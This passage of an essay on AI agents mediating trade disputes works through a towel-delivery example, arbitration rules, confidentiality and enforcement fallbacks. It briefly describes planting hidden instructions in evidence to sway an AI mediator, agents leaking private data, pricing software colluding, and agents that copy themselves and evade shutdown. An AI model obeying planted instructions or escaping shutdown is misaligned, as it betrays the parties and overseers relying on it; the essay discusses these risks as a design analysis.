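A mediator has to know what the agents agreed before she can propose anything. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a protocol that attaches a digital fingerprint of the exact terms to the payment, so that neither side can later pass off a different contract as the original. The fingerprint proves which words applied, but people can still disagree about what they mean. "Delivery by Friday", for example, might mean that the goods reach the door by then or that somebody signs for them.

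Suppose the towels are still worth $700 to the buyer, while the seller could get $500 for them elsewhere. Delivering them again would cost the seller $40. If the two sides don't settle, arbitrators will decide, and each has an even chance of winning. Under Stone's proposed fees, the buyer pays $80 to file and may forfeit the whole fee if it loses.

- If the buyer wins, it gets its $800 back, and the seller keeps towels worth $500.
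- If the seller wins, it has $760 after delivering the towels. The buyer has towels worth $700 but has lost the $80 fee, so it has $620.

On average, arbitration is worth $710 to the buyer and $630 to the seller. Delivering the towels at any price between $670 and $790 would leave both better off. At $730, each would be $60 better off than in arbitration.

The buyer also has a gate log showing that its staff locked the loading bay three hours early. If the seller saw the log, it would expect to win and would refuse anything below $800, so the buyer's agent will not show it to the seller. The agent might show it to a mediator who kept it secret. But as in the model by Hörner and colleagues, the agent has a reason to admit such a weakness only if hiding it is risky. The mediator could, for example, create that risk by sometimes sending the case to arbitration when both sides claim strong evidence.

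The seller would like the buyer to think it could resell for $600, but the true resale price does not affect what the buyer would win in arbitration. As in Fey and Ramsay's model, a mediator would probably gain little by keeping that price confidential. Confidentiality is most useful for evidence about who would win.

Confidentiality is also hard to guarantee. Poudel and colleagues designed their power-grid agents to negotiate without revealing their objectives, but Reid and colleagues cite research in which agents instructed to keep information private often disclosed it while trying to be helpful. A mediator might recommend $760 "in view of the closing time" and so reveal what is in the log. She could avoid this by giving no reason, but then she could hardly persuade anyone. A safer method is for the parties to use cryptography to prove a narrow fact, such as having enough money to pay,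 without revealing anything else.

The mediator's work should also be kept out of any later hearing. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since February, apply this idea to non-binding awards, which neither side may cite as evidence elsewhere. Under the ordinary procedure, an AI drafts a binding award, and a human arbitrator can rewrite it before signing. The parties can also agree to pause for up to 30 days and try mediation. The rules cover two-party disputes in general, so the hotel companies could use them, but their agents could not file a case on their own.

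### Keeping the mediator honest

Nuer chiefs usually came from outside the dominant clan. Similarly, an AI mediator would have no ties to either company or to the developer of either agent's model. If the mediator and the buyer's agent ran on the same model, they might make the same mistakes, and the seller could not be sure that the developer had no stake in the result. Companies often cannot tell which model the other side uses, so the rules would have to require each company to tell the mediator which model its agent runs on.

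Stone's draft draws arbitrators at random from a list that the parties accept before any dispute. This keeps the buyer and seller from choosing a friend, but Stone's own company compiles the list. Random selection also fails if one person controls many of the names on the list. If panels of three decide by majority, a cheat who bribed one arbitrator in ten would control only about 3 per cent of panels, but a cheat whose fake identities made up half the list would control half the panels.

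*SoK* (2026) describes this attack, along with bribery and collusion, as a threat to evaluators, the third parties who decide whether to release money from escrow. Under *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft escrow standard, a single evaluator alone can mark a job as complete. If someone bribes that evaluator, the buyer loses its money. If someone bribes a mediator who can only propose terms, the buyer can refuse them and go to arbitration, so the mediator is a less valuable target.

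A party could also try to manipulate an AI mediator by hiding instructions in the evidence, such as text in the seller's delivery receipt telling the mediator to recommend full payment. Reid and colleagues report that researchers found 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They suggest defences such as filtering what an agent reads and having another agent that cannot act paraphrase it first. These defences make attacks harder but do not rule them out, which is another reason to let the parties refuse a recommendation.

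Refusal does not protect against schemes that both parties take part in. Two agents with the same owner could stage a failed delivery to collect from whoever insures such losses. A mediator who knew the owners could spot this, but not if the owners' identities were faked. Sellers could also use a mediator to fix prices, since she would learn their costs over many disputes. They may be able to keep prices high without a mediator. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing software, although the programs could not communicate with each other. Someone outside the dispute would have to watch for such patterns, because neither party has a reason to complain.

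### Accepting terms without inviting attack

A Nuer family could accept cattle from a chief without looking weak, because brave families did so too. An agent has no pride to protect, but other agents may learn from its behaviour that they can cheat it. If the buyer threatens to stop trading and then accepts a $70 refund, the next seller may expect it to give in too.

One solution, inferred from the Nuer case, is for the buyer to announce its policy before any dispute. It could promise to stop trading with anyone who cheats it, but to accept reasonable terms from a mediator both sides had agreed on. Accepting $730 would then reveal nothing new about the buyer, because it had already promised to accept such terms in any dispute.

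The buyer's promise to accept mediated terms need not weaken its deterrent, provided that cheating still loses money on average. Suppose a seller could take the $800, send nothing, and expect the buyer to find out four times in five. If all three of the seller's customers then stopped trading with it, it would lose $1,140, so cheating would cost it $912 on average. If a mediator instead had it repay $1,100, the average cost would be $880. Both are more than the $800 it would gain. But if the mediator asked only for the $800 back, the average cost would be $640, and cheating would be profitable. The buyer should therefore promise to accept mediated terms for deliberate cheating only if they include a penalty, though it can accept less in an honest dispute about a locked door.

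The buyer also should not promise to accept whatever a mediator proposes. A company could invent an $800 claim and count on the mediator to split the difference. It would then gain $400, while under Stone's proposed fees it could forfeit at most $80. The buyer's promise should therefore require evidence and leave the buyer free to refuse the mediator's proposal.

### Replacing the spear

The main objection to borrowing from feuds is that Nuer mediation worked because both families were armed. Without some penalty for refusing to settle, the seller could keep the $800 and ignore the mediator. Agents could threaten to sabotage each other's systems, but a market shouldn't depend on such threats, because an attack could harm other customers and the victim might blame the wrong company.

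Safer fallbacks could replace the threat of violence. The table assumes that the seller has already received the $800 and that the towels turn out to be worthless.

| Fallback | What the seller loses | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer stops trading with it | $380 | The companies would never have traded again anyway |
| All three customers stop trading with it | $1,140 | The seller takes a new name, or customers cannot trust the complaint |
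| It forfeits its deposit | $500 | The deposit is too small, or its holder is dishonest |
| Human arbitration, with a court to enforce the award | $800 plus any costs | The sum is small, or nobody can find the owner |

Refusing to trade with the seller and taking the deposit would together cost the seller $880, enough to make cheating unprofitable, though neither would be enough alone. Refusing to trade does little between agents that will not meet again, as with distant Nuer sections. CoopEval similarly found that models cooperated far less when their partners kept changing.

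A deposit works between strangers, but it is coercive, even though its owner agreed to it in advance. It also shuts out small companies that cannot afford one.

Human courts can take money that a company never deposited, but they are expensive for a dispute over towels. Filing under the American Arbitration Association's AI-led rules costs $2,500. If the winner recovered the fee, the buyer would gain $800 by winning and lose $2,500 by losing, so it should file only if it was more than 76 per cent sure of winning. The fee would hardly matter for an $80,000 order.

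Court outcomes may also be hard to predict. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises a paper by its president and a law professor, who expect courts to apply older legal doctrines to agents, with costly and inconsistent results. The association sells an alternative to the courts, so it has an interest in this view, but the concern is reasonable.

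For small disputes, the best fallback is probably a modest deposit plus the loss of future trade, with courts reserved for large ones. This arrangement still involves coercion, because the agents' owners have a common enforcer, the courts. An agent cannot be sued, as *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out, but its owner can, and a court can seize the owner's money.

Nonviolent fallbacks lack some advantages of the threat of revenge. A Nuer family could threaten revenge without a registry, deposit or working court, and even a small family could hurt a large one. A small hotel that stops buying from a huge supplier hurts mainly itself. These fallbacks also don't work against an agent without an owner. Reid and colleagues discuss the possibility of agents that copy themselves, obtain their own computing power and evade shutdown. Such an agent would have no deposit to forfeit and no owner to sue,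 and it could drop its name whenever other agents refused to deal with it. A mediator could still offer it a settlement but would have very little leverage.
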